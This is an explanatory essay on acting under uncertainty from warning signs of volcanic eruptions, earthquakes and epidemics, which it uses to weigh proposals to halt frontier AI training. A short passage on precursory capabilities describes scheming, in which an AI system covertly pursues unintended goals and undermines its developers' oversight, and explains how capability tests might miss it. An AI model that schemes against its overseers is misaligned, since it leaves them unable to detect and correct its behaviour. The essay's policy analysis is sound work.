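# Acting on warning signs before volcanic eruptions, earthquakes and epidemics, and what this teaches about halting AI training

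## Warning signs, alarms and the authorities who act on them

When the ground starts to shake under a volcano, a local official may have to decide the same day whether to evacuate a town, knowing that most such episodes end without an eruption. Italian officials faced this decision in the early 1980s at Campi Flegrei, a volcanic area near Naples, when earthquakes shook the town of Pozzuoli and the ground beneath it rose. Scientists disagreed about the cause. The authorities evacuated and rehoused 40,000 people, and the volcano did not erupt.

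Public authorities have long experience of deciding whether to act on warning signs of volcanic eruptions, earthquakes and epidemics. They act on indirect signs that often come to nothing, because by the time a danger is certain it may be too late to get people out of its way. People who work on AI policy now ask whether warning signs should likewise be enough to stop training the most capable AI models, before anyone has proof that a model is dangerous.

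### Signals, base rates and errors

A precursor signal, or warning sign, is an observation, short of the disaster itself, that indicates a disaster has become more likely. For volcanoes the usual signal is unrest, which *Global volcanic unrest in the 21st century* (Phillipson, Sobradelo and Gottsmann, 2013) defines as a departure from a volcano's normal behavior that causes concern because an eruption may follow. Unrest can mean earthquakes, swelling or sinking ground, escaping gas, unusual heat or changes in a crater lake. The study reviewed reports on 228 volcanoes from January 2000 to July 2011. At stratovolcanoes (steep cones) and large calderas (basins left by a collapse), about half the cases of unrest ended in an eruption. At shield volcanoes (broad and gently sloping), the share was 78%, but that is only seven of nine volcanoes. *Global analysis of the relative timing of volcanic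 unrest and eruption* (Roman, 2023) later sorted more than 4,000 reports on 427 volcanoes and confirmed that over half of unrest episodes do not lead directly to an eruption. The true share is probably higher, since observers tend to report unrest less consistently when no eruption follows.

How much an official can learn from a warning sign depends on the base rate, which is how often the disaster happens in comparable situations, whether or not the sign appears. *Global link between deformation and volcanic eruption quantified by satellite imagery* (Biggs, Ebmeier and colleagues, 2014) examines one sign, ground deformation, using satellite radar records of 198 volcanoes over 18 years. Of these volcanoes, 34 erupted, a base rate of 17%. Eruptions occurred at 25 of the 54 volcanoes where the ground had deformed (46%) and at 9 of the 144 where it had not (6%). An eruption was therefore much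 more likely at a volcano that had deformed, but still less likely than not. These figures somewhat overstate the value of deformation as a warning, because they include deformation during and after eruptions. When Biggs and colleagues counted only deformation that came first, the 46% fell to 31%.

An authority either raises an alarm or does not, and the disaster either follows or does not. That makes four possible outcomes.

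| | Disaster follows | No disaster follows |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Timely alarm: people have a chance to get out of the way | False alarm: people bear the cost of protection and nothing happens |
| No alarm | Miss: the disaster catches people unprepared | Correct silence: life goes on as usual |

An alarm that comes too late to act on counts as a miss. If an authority had raised an alarm at every deforming volcano in the satellite study and nowhere else, it would have had at most 25 timely alarms, along with 29 false alarms, at least 9 misses and 135 cases where it correctly raised no alarm.

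A false alarm in this sense is not necessarily a mistake. An official who evacuates a town each time the chance of eruption is 40% will see no eruption in most cases, but may still have been right every time. Whether an alarm was false also depends on how long one waits. Unrest at Rabaul, in Papua New Guinea, cost the country more than US$22 million in 1983–85 without an eruption, but the volcano erupted about ten years later. Anyone counting false alarms therefore has to fix the time window in advance.

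The two kinds of error trade off against each other. This is easy to see in the forecasting program that *Automatic precursor recognition* describes for Whakaari, an island volcano in New Zealand.

Every ten minutes, the program analyzes the last 48 hours of ground tremor and makes 100 yes-or-no predictions of whether an eruption will occur in the next 48 hours. It issues an alert when the average of those predictions passes a chosen threshold. *Automatic precursor recognition and real-time forecasting of sudden explosive volcanic eruptions* explains that a lower threshold misses fewer eruptions but produces more false alarms. A missed eruption can do more harm than a false alarm. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) contrast the recurring, manageable disruption of false alarms with eruptions that struck with little or no warning,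 such as those that killed 63 people at Ontake in Japan in 2014 and 22 at Whakaari in 2019. Lowering the threshold cannot prevent every miss, because, as *Understanding and forecasting sudden explosive eruptions* points out, the signs at some volcanoes are absent or scientists cannot tell them from background noise even in hindsight.

Even a good signal is of little use if it comes an hour before the disaster. Lead time, the time between a usable signal and the disaster, varies widely. In the data of Phillipson and colleagues, unrest before an eruption lasted a median of 35 days at stratovolcanoes, about twice that at large calderas and 137 days at shield volcanoes. At complex volcanoes, which have several vents or overlapping cones, the median was two days, but this is based on only three eruptions. The usable lead time is shorter than these figures because some of the time passes before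 scientists recognize that the activity is unusual.

### Three warning systems

More than 80 observatories around the world monitor volcanoes and inform the officials responsible for public safety, according to Fearnley and Beaven (2018) in *Volcano alert level systems*. Once unrest begins, officials want to know whether the volcano will erupt, when, where and how violently. *The cascading origin of the 2018 Kīlauea eruption* acknowledges that observatories have to offer an assessment even though they usually cannot answer those questions with confidence. Most observatories summarize the assessment as an alert level on a published scale of seriousness. In the United States and New Zealand, the level describes only what the volcano is doing, while in Japan it also indicates which areas are dangerous and how far an evacuation should extend.

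Seismologists have less reliable warning signs. A prediction would have to give an earthquake's time, place and magnitude, and the United States Geological Survey (USGS) says no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. Seismologists can only give probabilities. The American Geosciences Institute's *Geoscience FAQ* puts the chance that an earthquake will be followed by a large one nearby within three days at just over 6% worldwide. An authority that evacuated after every earthquake would therefore be wrong about 94% of the time. It would also get no warning of many large earthquakes, since only about half of California's biggest earthquakes had foreshocks, the smaller earthquakes that come before a main one. Some seismological agencies nevertheless publish short-term probabilities regularly, a practice known as operational earthquake forecasting.

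Earthquake early warning systems detect an earthquake that has already begun and alert places that the shaking has not yet reached. People get between a few seconds and a few minutes, enough to take cover but not to evacuate a city. Japan and Mexico have such systems, and the American one, ShakeAlert, now operates in California, Oregon and Washington, as Scientific American's *We May Never Predict Earthquakes, but We Can Make Them Less Deadly* reports. These systems do not have to interpret an ambiguous swarm of small earthquakes days ahead, which is the harder problem and the relevant one here.

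For epidemics, the World Health Organization (WHO) collects reports from governments under a treaty, the International Health Regulations (IHR). States must notify WHO of an acute health event that meets at least two of the four criteria listed in *Disseminating information on acute public health events globally*: serious impact, an unusual or unexpected character, a significant risk of international spread, and a risk of travel or trade restrictions. WHO can then declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), a formal finding that an outbreak is extraordinary, threatens other states and may need a coordinated response. It can recommend measures but cannot compel states to take them. The declaration depends more on what an outbreak might become than on the harm so far. On 16 May 2026 WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda,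 with eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. It did not declare one over a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship that month, although a similar share of the patients had died. Craig, Sheel and colleagues (2026), in *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?*, attribute the difference largely to Ebola's greater capacity to spread, along with political and social factors.

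### The case for halting AI training on warning signs

A training halt stops the training of AI models above some level of capability, either for a set time or until conditions are met. It might cover one company, one country or, by agreement, several rival powers. Gan (2026) models the last case in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so proposals rely on stand-ins, such as a cap on the computing power a developer may use to train a model. Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that such a cap would not by itself stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained within it.

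AI companies have proposed milder measures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a suggestion by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories adopt common limits and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a particular milestone. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wants development to slow down but opposes a stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and partly because the world would forgo AI's benefits. In the terms of the table above, he objects that false alarms would do great harm.

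The argument for acting on warning signs starts from the harm that waiting can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI abilities advance quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. If the first proof of a dangerous capability is a model that already has it, a halt comes too late to prevent that model from being created.

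Some researchers therefore look for precursory capabilities, lesser abilities that a model needs before it can have a dangerous one. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) gives the example of scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A system must be able to reason that people can affect it before it can reason about the need to undermine their oversight. A test for the simpler ability might then give warning of the more dangerous one.

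That works only if there is a gap between the two and someone tests the model during it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes how the plan could fail. The gap may be shorter than the interval between tests, so the dangerous ability appears before the next test. Or the dangerous ability may appear without the expected precursor, just as some volcanoes erupt without recognizable unrest. A model may also go from the precursor to the dangerous ability without more computing power, because a better algorithm or further work on a finished model can add abilities.

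False alarms are harder to recognize in AI than at a volcano. Evacuating a town does not affect the volcano, so the authorities eventually find out whether it erupts. A training halt is meant to keep the dangerous model from existing, so if nothing bad happens afterwards, people cannot tell from that alone whether the warning sign was misleading or the halt worked. Epidemic control has the same difficulty, because an outbreak that health workers contain early can later look as if it was never much of a threat.

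### Measuring, advising and deciding

Measuring, advising and deciding are separate jobs, even when one organization does more than one of them. Measuring is collecting the observations, advising is explaining what they mean for the choice at hand, and deciding is making that choice and answering for it.

The response to unrest at Kīlauea, in Hawaii, on 30 September 2026 illustrates the division. Earthquakes under the volcano's summit increased at about two in the afternoon. By eleven that night the Hawaiian Volcano Observatory had detected about 40, and its tiltmeters, which record small changes in the slope of the ground, indicated that magma was pushing in at shallow depth. USGS (2026), which runs the observatory, advised that the episode might end without magma reaching the surface or might open a new fissure in the summit area. It left the alert level unchanged and stayed in contact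 with the national park and the county's civil defense agency. Its notice contained no order to evacuate or close anything.

Volcanologists disagree about how strict this division should be. According to Fearnley and Beaven, Papale wants scientists to supply probabilities based only on scientific knowledge and leave everything else to officials. He would abolish alert levels. Fearnley and Beaven, who drew on interviews and observation at the five USGS volcano observatories, reply that scientists cannot confine themselves to science when they talk to officials, and should not try. Officials need information that is relevant to their problem and that they regard as legitimate, which requires two-way conversation. Fearnley and Beaven are probably right about how advice works in practice. But the separation still matters for responsibility, because when an alert level automatically triggers an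 evacuation, the scientist who raises the level has in effect decided to evacuate people.

The WHO system divides the work of detecting and responding to epidemics among different bodies. Governments do most of the measuring, and *Study on major legal issues and solutions in pandemic treaty negotiations* stresses how far WHO relies on what they choose to communicate. An Emergency Committee of outside experts advises WHO's Director-General, who decides whether to declare an emergency. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* describes how this process led to the first declaration under the current rules, in April 2009, over a new strain of influenza. Even after a declaration, each government decides for itself how to respond.

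AI developers often themselves test their models, interpret the results and decide whether to continue. Amodei's proposals would move part of this work outside the company, to embedded evaluators with the same access as employees and to governments, which would help set the pace. The nearest existing body for international advice is the group of more than 100 experts behind the *International AI Safety Report*. 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. The group synthesizes the evidence on AI in general, which is a different task from advising a government within days on whether a particular test result is reason enough to stop.

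## Estimating how likely disaster is once a warning sign appears

When an alarm sounds at a volcano, officials need to know how likely an eruption has become. Often they are told instead how good the alarm is, for example that it sounds before 80% of eruptions. An alarm that good can still be wrong most of the times it sounds. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

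### Bayes' rule by counting

Suppose that 30 of 100 episodes of volcanic unrest end in an eruption, and that an alarm sounds in 80% of those 30 episodes and 40% of the other 70.

| | Eruption | No eruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 24 | 28 | 52 |
| No alarm | 6 | 42 | 48 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The alarm sounds 52 times and an eruption follows 24 times, so the chance of an eruption after an alarm is 24/52, or 46%. When the alarm does not sound, the chance is 6/48, or 12.5%.

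Now suppose that only 15 of the 100 episodes end in an eruption. The alarm still sounds in 80% of those, which makes 12 hits, and in 40% of the other 85, which makes 34 false alarms. The chance of an eruption after an alarm falls to 12/46, or 26%. Because eruptions are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms, even though the instruments work as well as before.

Bayes' rule puts the same calculation into symbols, where the vertical bar means "given":

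P(eruption | alarm) = P(alarm | eruption) × P(eruption) ÷ P(alarm)

In the first example this is 0.8 × 0.3 ÷ 0.52 = 0.46, or 46%. Working with odds is quicker. The alarm is twice as common in episodes that end in an eruption as in those that don't (80% against 40%), so it doubles the odds of an eruption. Odds of 30 to 70 become 60 to 70, which is again a probability of 46%, and odds of 15 to 85 become 30 to 85, which is 26%.

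Calculating the probability of disaster after a warning sign requires the base rate of disasters, the share of disasters that the sign precedes, and the share of harmless episodes in which the sign also appears. The last figure is often missing because observers underreport harmless episodes.

### How volcano alerts have performed

Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014) made the largest check on real volcano alerts in *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*. They began with 291 eruptions at 133 volcanoes and kept the 194 where the observatory already had an alert scale and had left a continuous record. These eruptions occurred at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. For each, they traced the alert level from 30 days before the eruption until its end. They also collected alerts that observatories had raised and then lowered without an eruption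 in the next 30 days.

| Class | What happened to the alert level | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | It did not change before or during the eruption | 75 |
| Too late | It first rose after the eruption began | 76 |
| Premature | It rose, then fell again before the eruption | 5 |
| Almost | It rose before the eruption, but not to a high level | 28 |
| Timely | It rose in steps and was suitably high when the eruption began | 10 |
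| Unrest without eruption | It rose, then fell, and no eruption came | about 59 |

The last number is an inference from the paper's statement that such cases were 33% of all alerts issued.

Winson and colleagues counted the "almost" and "timely" classes as accurate, which together cover 38 of the 194 eruptions, a share they give as 19%. They also report a success rate of 55% for alerts rather than eruptions. This rate counts alerts for unrest without eruption as successes, because reports from the time confirmed the unrest. It leaves out the 75 missed eruptions, since there was no alert to judge. Including them would lower the rate to about 38%.

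An official deciding whether to act on an alert also needs to know how often an eruption follows one. Excluding alerts raised after an eruption had started, observatories raised about 102 alerts, and eruptions followed 43 of them. That is roughly 40%, close to the figure in the invented example above. The real figure is probably lower, because Winson and colleagues excluded volcanoes that had not erupted since modern alert levels began. Any alerts at those volcanoes were false alarms, which the count omits. Winson and colleagues also could not count episodes of unrest that led to neither an alert nor an eruption.

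Volcanoes with better monitoring had accurate alerts more often. At volcanoes with one or two seismometers within 10 kilometers, 14% of eruptions had an accurate alert. The share was 43% at volcanoes with three or four seismometers nearby, along with satellite positioning and gas measurements. It was about 50% at the best-equipped volcanoes, but there were only four of them. Winson and colleagues could not find out what equipment each volcano had when it erupted, so they used the latest information. The comparison may therefore count instruments that were installed after the eruptions.

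Alert accuracy also varied with the type of volcano. At volcanoes with an open vent, gas escapes continuously and small eruptions are frequent. Where the vent is closed, rising magma has to break rock, which produces stronger signals. The share of accurate alerts was 29% at closed vents and 15% at open ones. Closed vents also had a higher share of alerts without an eruption (42%, against 28%), perhaps because magma often starts to rise and then stops. Larger eruptions were easier to anticipate than small steam explosions, which may give no recognizable sign.

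Some of the late alerts reflect judgments about how many people were at risk as much as failures to forecast the eruption. At Sinabung in 2013, Indonesian volcanologists held back the highest alert level even while ash rose 7 to 10 kilometers, because few people were at risk. They waited until the lava dome at the summit became likely to collapse. Such a decision is hard to distinguish from a poor forecast in a study that compares alert levels with eruptions.

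Winson and colleagues conclude that observatories should raise alerts more freely, even when the science is still uncertain. They point out that missed and late alerts outnumber premature ones by 151 to 5. This comparison understates the downsides of their advice, because it counts an alert as "premature" only if an eruption eventually followed. The false alarms that worry officials are the roughly 59 alerts with no eruption. Winson and colleagues do ask each country to weigh the downsides of more alerts for itself.

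### Japan's volcanic warnings

The Japan Meteorological Agency issues a warning whenever it raises a volcano's alert level from 1 to 2 or higher. Takagi and Yamasato, in *Volcanic warnings based on appropriate evaluations of volcanic activities*, reviewed 69 periods of unrest at 18 volcanoes between December 2007 and March 2025. They counted 14 hits, 45 false alarms and 10 misses, and summarized them with a threat score, a measure that weather forecasters also use:

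threat score = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms + misses)

The threat score ranges from 0, for a record with no hits, to 1, for a perfect record. The Japanese score is 14/69, or 0.20. The score leaves out correct silences, which is convenient because nobody has a full count of them, but it treats a false alarm as being as bad as a miss, which few officials would accept. It also hides the difference between the share of eruptions that were preceded by a warning (14 of 24, or 58%) and the share of warnings that were followed by an eruption (14 of 59, or 24%).

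Takagi and Yamasato describe their threat score of 0.20 as consistent with the 19% that Winson and colleagues found worldwide. But the 19% leaves out false alarms, which a threat score includes. A threat score from the worldwide counts would be roughly 38/253, or 0.15.

One reason for the many false alarms is the way the agency sets its criteria. Takagi and Yamasato give the example of a volcano that has erupted three times, after daily earthquake counts that peaked at 60, 70 and 30. The agency would set the criterion at 30, low enough to have caught all three eruptions. Even if the volcano once had 40 earthquakes in a day without erupting, the criterion would stay at 30, and the agency accepts that some warnings will be false alarms. About half the volcanoes with alert levels have never erupted under observation. For these, the agency uses either the criteria from a similar volcano or the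 most abnormal reading on record.

Even criteria based on past eruptions can fail at the next one. Before Ontake erupted on 27 September 2014, the Japan Meteorological Agency kept its alert level at 1 because the signs were weaker than those before the volcano's 2007 eruption. The eruption began at 11:52, and the agency raised the level to 3 at 12:36, according to a timeline from Japan's Cabinet Office.

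Asamayama, in central Japan, has one of the country's highest threat scores, 0.40. Scientists have monitored it from an observatory since 1911 and know its usual pattern of swelling ground, more earthquakes and more escaping gas. This pattern appeared five times between 2000 and 2018, each time with an eruption. Based on those years alone, the probability of an eruption when the pattern appeared would have been 100%. In August 2019 the volcano had two small eruptions without the pattern. The pattern then appeared without an eruption in 2020 and 2023, which lowered the rate to five out of seven.

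The agency has since added a second set of criteria for Asamayama. Before the 2019 eruptions, low-frequency earthquakes became rarer and higher-frequency ones more common, probably because the channel to the crater was partly blocked. Under the new criteria, the agency would have raised the level 75 hours before the first of those eruptions. This is weak evidence that the criteria work, because Takagi and Yamasato describe finding the thresholds by trial and error using the same two eruptions, and only future unrest can test them properly.

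### A hundredfold increase that stays below 1%

Seismologists have far more events to count than volcanologists, but the disaster they worry about is much rarer. USGS's *What is the probability that an earthquake is a foreshock* puts the worldwide chance that an earthquake will be followed by a larger one nearby within a week at about 5%.

An earthquake can be larger than the one before it without being dangerous. A magnitude 3.4 after a magnitude 3.0, for example, would hardly damage anything. *Foreshocks and time-dependent earthquake hazard assessment in southern California* (1985) estimates the chance of a larger earthquake separately from the chance of a dangerous one. An earthquake of magnitude 3 or more had a 6% chance of being followed by a larger one within five days and 10 kilometers, whether the first was a magnitude 3 or a magnitude 5. But the chance of a main shock of at least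 magnitude 5 was below 1% after an earthquake of magnitude 3 or more, and about 6.5% after one of magnitude 5 or more. The main shock was most likely to come within the first hour, before an authority could do much.

A warning sign can greatly raise the probability of disaster and still leave it small. Suppose a town's chance of a destructive earthquake in an ordinary week is 1 in 20,000, or about one earthquake in 385 years. If a swarm of small earthquakes makes a destructive one a hundred times as likely, the chance for that week rises to 1 in 200, or 0.5%. If the town evacuated at every such swarm, no destructive earthquake would follow 199 times out of 200. That chance may justify checking supplies and escape routes, which is roughly what Japanese authorities ask of people in their earthquake advisories.

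*Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen, Gasparini and colleagues, 2011) reports that short-term earthquake probabilities can change by orders of magnitude but typically remain below 1% per day. Italy's civil protection department appointed the commission that wrote the report after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which followed a swarm of smaller ones. The commission reviewed proposed precursors, including radon gas, groundwater levels, electrical signals and animal behavior, and found that none had yet produced a successful method of short-term prediction.

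Forecasters model how earthquakes cluster. Eos' *Operational earthquake forecasting* explains one such model, in which every earthquake can trigger aftershocks, which can trigger more. The expected rate of earthquakes is a steady background rate plus the rate of all these aftershocks. Current models cannot forecast a large earthquake with high probability.

Foreshocks can precede most main shocks even if only 5% of earthquakes turn out to be foreshocks, because small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones. PreventionWeb reports that the seismologist Daniel Trugman and his colleagues found foreshocks, many of them tiny, before nearly 72% of the main shocks they examined in southern California. That percentage is easily mistaken for the chance that an earthquake is a foreshock.

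Seismologists sometimes arrive at a high probability, but from very little data. According to a USGS publication, they once estimated a 37% chance that an earthquake of magnitude 4.5 or more in a particular spot at Parkfield, California, would be a foreshock. They based this on only four earlier main shocks that century, at least two of which had magnitude 5 foreshocks, and on the assumption that the next main shock was imminent.

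### Haicheng and Tangshan

The best-known case for acting on foreshocks is Haicheng, a Chinese city of 90,000 people. On the evening of 4 February 1975, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake destroyed or seriously damaged almost 90% of its buildings. The authorities had evacuated people earlier that day. An early USGS account estimated that such an earthquake might ordinarily have caused 100,000 casualties and called the prediction an extraordinary achievement. The Geophysical Institute's *Earthquake Prediction* reported that nobody had died.

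According to the geology blog Highly Allochthonous' *A genuine quake prediction, or inspired guesswork?* (2006), Kelin Wang of the Geological Survey of Canada and his colleagues reinvestigated the Haicheng prediction after gaining access to formerly secret documents and to people who had taken part. That's Mags' *This Day in History* reports that they put the death toll at 2,041 and found that individual scientists had made short-term predictions but officials had not. They described the process as "a blend of confusion, empirical analysis, intuitive judgment and good luck" and concluded that the foreshocks alone had prompted the final decision to evacuate. The evacuation probably saved many lives, but it does not establish that anyone had a dependable method, and USGS no longer counts Haicheng as a successful prediction.

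About 18 months later, on 28 July 1976, an earthquake struck Tangshan, 450 kilometers away, and killed some 240,000 people. The authorities had issued no warning. WHOI's *Earthshaking Events* points out that Tangshan had no foreshocks, the sign that had led officials to evacuate Haicheng.

Other possible signs did appear before the Tangshan earthquake. China's monitoring program included professional stations and up to 35,000 amateur groups in schools, factories and public buildings. They measured radon in well water, water levels and electric currents in the ground, among other things. The results were confusing, according to Sornette, Mearns and Wheatley (2020) in *Revisiting the predictability of the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes*. Gravity and magnetic anomalies tended to appear farther from Tangshan as the earthquake approached, and some of the last radon anomalies were over 400 kilometers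 away. Stress anomalies were concentrated more around Beijing.

Sornette and colleagues think the information was still usable. They counted all the anomalies together instead of interpreting each one. There were 102 anomalies in the last year before the Tangshan earthquake, up from 25 in the previous year. Before Haicheng, the number rose from 10 to 38. They fitted a curve to the accelerating count for Tangshan, simulated a real-time forecast and concluded that such a method might give a few days' warning.

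Their evidence is weaker than it looks from those numbers. The anomalies come from a list that a scientist published in 1981, after both earthquakes, and Sornette and colleagues presume that he included only stations that had recorded an anomaly. He listed 13 stations for ground currents, but a map in the official review shows 41, of which 15 recorded no anomaly. An unusually dry period before the Tangshan earthquake may also have lowered the water in wells and raised radon levels. Sornette and colleagues consider this but argue that the anomalies' alignment with geological structures suggests the earthquake contributed too. They acknowledge that they have too little data to describe what readings are normal when no earthquake is coming.

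That last gap is the most serious, because both of their series end in a major earthquake. To apply Bayes' rule, they would also need periods in which anomalies multiplied and no earthquake followed. Judging Haicheng's foreshocks requires the same kind of data. If 20 cities evacuated after swarms of small earthquakes and a large one struck only one of them, that city would become famous for its prediction and most people would never hear of the other 19. A list of famous successes would then make a sign that is right 5% of the time look almost infallible. Haicheng and Tangshan together supply one hit and one miss but no count of false alarms, so we can't calculate even a threat score from them.

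### Why epidemics have no comparable false-alarm rate

International epidemic alarms have no equivalent of the Japanese count of hits, false alarms and misses. WHO has declared only a handful of emergencies since the first in 2009, too few for a stable percentage. No one has a complete list of outbreaks that died out early, either, because many probably went unnoticed.

People also disagree about what counts as the disaster. A volcano either erupts or does not, but an outbreak can spread widely and kill few people, or kill most of those infected and stay within one district. The influenza that prompted the 2009 declaration spread to much of the world but was milder than many had feared. The declaration was correct if it is judged as a warning of international spread, but a false alarm if it is judged as a warning of deaths on the scale of the worst influenza pandemics.

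The greatest obstacle is that responding to a warning changes the outcome. Using the numbers from the volcano example, imagine 100 outbreaks, 30 of which would become epidemics if nobody intervened. The alarm sounds for 24 of those and for 28 of the harmless ones, so it is right 46% of the time. Health workers respond to every alarm and stop half of the 24 epidemics. Only 12 of the 52 alarms are then followed by an epidemic, so the alarm appears to be right 23% of the time, although it is as accurate as before.

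If the response always worked, no epidemic would follow any of the 52 alarms, and the only epidemics would be the six that came without an alarm. Someone who didn't know about the response might conclude that alarms are useless, or even that epidemics happen only when nobody expects them. An authority that raised its alarm threshold for that reason would then allow epidemics it had been preventing.

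Epidemiologists can try to correct for this by modeling how far an outbreak would have spread without intervention, for example from its growth before any measures began. But people also start avoiding infection on their own once they hear about a disease, and growth slows anyway as more of the population becomes immune, so the estimate depends on how the model handles both. Comparing places that acted with places that did not can also mislead, because the worst-affected places often act first and most strongly, and their measures may then seem to have made matters worse.

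If AI training were halted, the only direct comparison would come from developers who kept training anyway, which is what a halt is supposed to prevent.

The three hazards differ in how much of the calculation rests on counting and how much on assumptions.

| Hazard | Measured | Modeled | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | Earthquakes, ground movement and gas; in Japan, 14 of 59 warnings led to an eruption | How magma is moving and whether the present unrest will end in an eruption | How many episodes of unrest led to neither an alert nor an eruption; what signs to expect at volcanoes that have never erupted under observation |
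| Earthquakes | How often a larger earthquake follows nearby, about 5% within a week | How the probability changes from day to day as earthquakes cluster | Whether any sign can identify a foreshock before the main shock; how often anomalies like those before Tangshan come to nothing |
| Epidemics | Reported cases, deaths and places affected | How far an outbreak would have spread without a response | What share of alarms were false |

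## Deciding when experts disagree, as in Guadeloupe in 1976

Counting past cases is little help at a volcano that has not erupted magma for centuries. La Soufrière, on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, last erupted magma in about 1530. When it became restless in 1975, officials had to rely on the judgment of volcanologists, who later argued in public over whether the people living below it were in danger. The authorities evacuated about 73,000 people for months, and no magma reached the surface.

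### From the first earthquakes to the evacuation

*Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) includes a timeline of the crisis. The observatory on the volcano normally recorded about 15 small earthquakes a month, but it recorded a swarm of 30 in three days of July 1975, nearly 300 between mid-November and the end of December, and 607 in March 1976. Michel Feuillard, who ran the observatory, warned in November 1975 that the unrest could lead to an eruption. The prefect, who represents the French government on the island, asked for an evacuation plan.

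On the morning of 8 July 1976 the volcano exploded, opening a crack 400 meters long and dropping ash on the towns below. About 25,000 people fled without an official order. The explosion was phreatic, meaning that hot rock had turned groundwater into steam, which burst out and carried old rock with it.

Haroun Tazieff, who headed the volcano observatories of the Institut de Physique du Globe (IPG) in Paris, arrived five days later and declared the inhabited area safe. Nearly everyone was home by 22 July. His written account, IPG's *Rapport de la mission volcanologique au volcan de la Soufrière* (1976), is more guarded. It puts the chance of an eruption within several days at almost zero and forecasts about a week of calm from 17 July. That week would restart each day unless new eruptive activity changed the situation.

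New explosions followed almost at once, on 24, 25 and 27 July. Under the terms of his own report, Tazieff needed to redo his forecast. But on 26 July he told the prefect that the volcano was only repeating what it had done on 8 July, and he left for an expedition to Ecuador. He advised the prefect to call John Tomblin, who ran the seismic research unit in Trinidad, if anything changed.

On 10 August Tomblin estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50% chance of a large eruption. This gives an overall chance of 12.5%. The timeline includes no other numerical estimate by a scientist before the evacuation.

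Two days later the volcano gave off more ash, and scientists on the island reported that 40% of it was fresh volcanic glass. Such glass forms when magma cools quickly, so if they were right, new magma was close to the surface. Robert Brousse, the Paris professor who led the government's scientific team, arrived on 13 August and judged that the situation had become much worse. The prefect, Jean-Claude Aurousseau, began evacuating the nearest towns.

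*Les événements de 1976 en Guadeloupe* (de Vanssay, 1979) describes how the final decision to evacuate took less than two hours. At seven in the morning on 15 August, Brousse called the scientists and the prefect together. He said he had been thinking all night and that the ash closely resembled the ash from Montagne Pelée, on Martinique, before its eruption of 1902. He telephoned Paris for agreement. At about a quarter to nine, the prefect ordered everyone over the radio to leave. About 33,600 people had left since 12 August, and another 40,000 left by nine that night without injuries, while about 2,000 refused to go.

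### What the prefect had to go on

The eruption of Montagne Pelée on Martinique that began in 1902 was the deadliest of the twentieth century, killing 29,000 people and destroying the town of Saint-Pierre, according to *Ongoing multiparameter unrest at the Montagne Pelée volcano on Martinique*. Everyone in the French Caribbean knew about it. The president of France had also visited Guadeloupe in May 1976 and asked for zero risk. *The review of the 1975-1977 eruption of La Soufrière de Guadeloupe (FWI)* (Beauducel and Besson, 2008) gives the demand as "zero fatality". Taken literally, this did not allow the prefect to weigh the chance of an eruption against the harm an evacuation would do, a calculation that a cost-loss threshold makes explicit.

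An evacuation that began only when an eruption did might also have finished too late. Officials had said in March that people would have 72 hours to get to safety once the order came, while Tazieff expected at least two days between the start of an eruption and its most violent phase. Even this may have been too optimistic, because *The 1975–1977 crisis of la Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)* (Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues, 1983) mentions at least two eruptions in the region in which devastating flows of hot gas and ash came less than two days after the onset.

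The prefect had little local knowledge to weigh against these fears. The observatory was rudimentary, and geologists had only begun to study the volcano's past activity. De Vanssay observes that the prefect acted only after a scientific diagnosis and in line with it. In practice he followed whichever expert was leading at the time, so people went home in July under Tazieff and had to leave in August under Brousse. Tazieff was in Ecuador on 15 August, so the prefect ordered the evacuation without questioning the two experts together.

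### Steam or magma?

Scientists agreed that steam had caused the explosion of 8 July but disagreed about what had produced the steam. If groundwater had met rock that was already hot, further explosions would probably be small and dangerous only near the summit. If new magma was rising, the volcano might produce a nuée ardente, the kind of fast, hot avalanche that destroyed Saint-Pierre.

Tazieff's report contains most of the case for steam alone, and Beauducel and Besson compare his arguments with what scientists learned afterwards.

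| Evidence in 1976 | Favored at the time | Later findings |
|---|---|---|
| La Soufrière had no violent eruption in its recorded history, and nuées ardentes and pumice made up under a quarter of its deposits | Steam only | Geologists found evidence of repeated collapses of the volcano's flank, several with magmatic blasts |
| Earthquake swarms elsewhere in the Caribbean, as on Montserrat, had ended without an eruption | Steam only | Montserrat's volcano began erupting in 1995 |
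| Earthquakes were 2 to 6 km deep, so any magma would need months or years to arrive | Steam only | In several swarms, the earthquakes moved upward from about 6 km within minutes or hours |
| The ash of 8 July was old rock | Steam only | Later ash was old rock too |
| Earthquakes were far more frequent than usual | Rising magma | The energy probably did come from a magma chamber |
| Observers reported sulfur dioxide, a gas that magma gives off | Rising magma | No measurements from the time were ever published, and the gas can also form in the air from hydrogen sulfide |
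| The August ash seemed to contain fresh glass | Rising magma | The identification was wrong |

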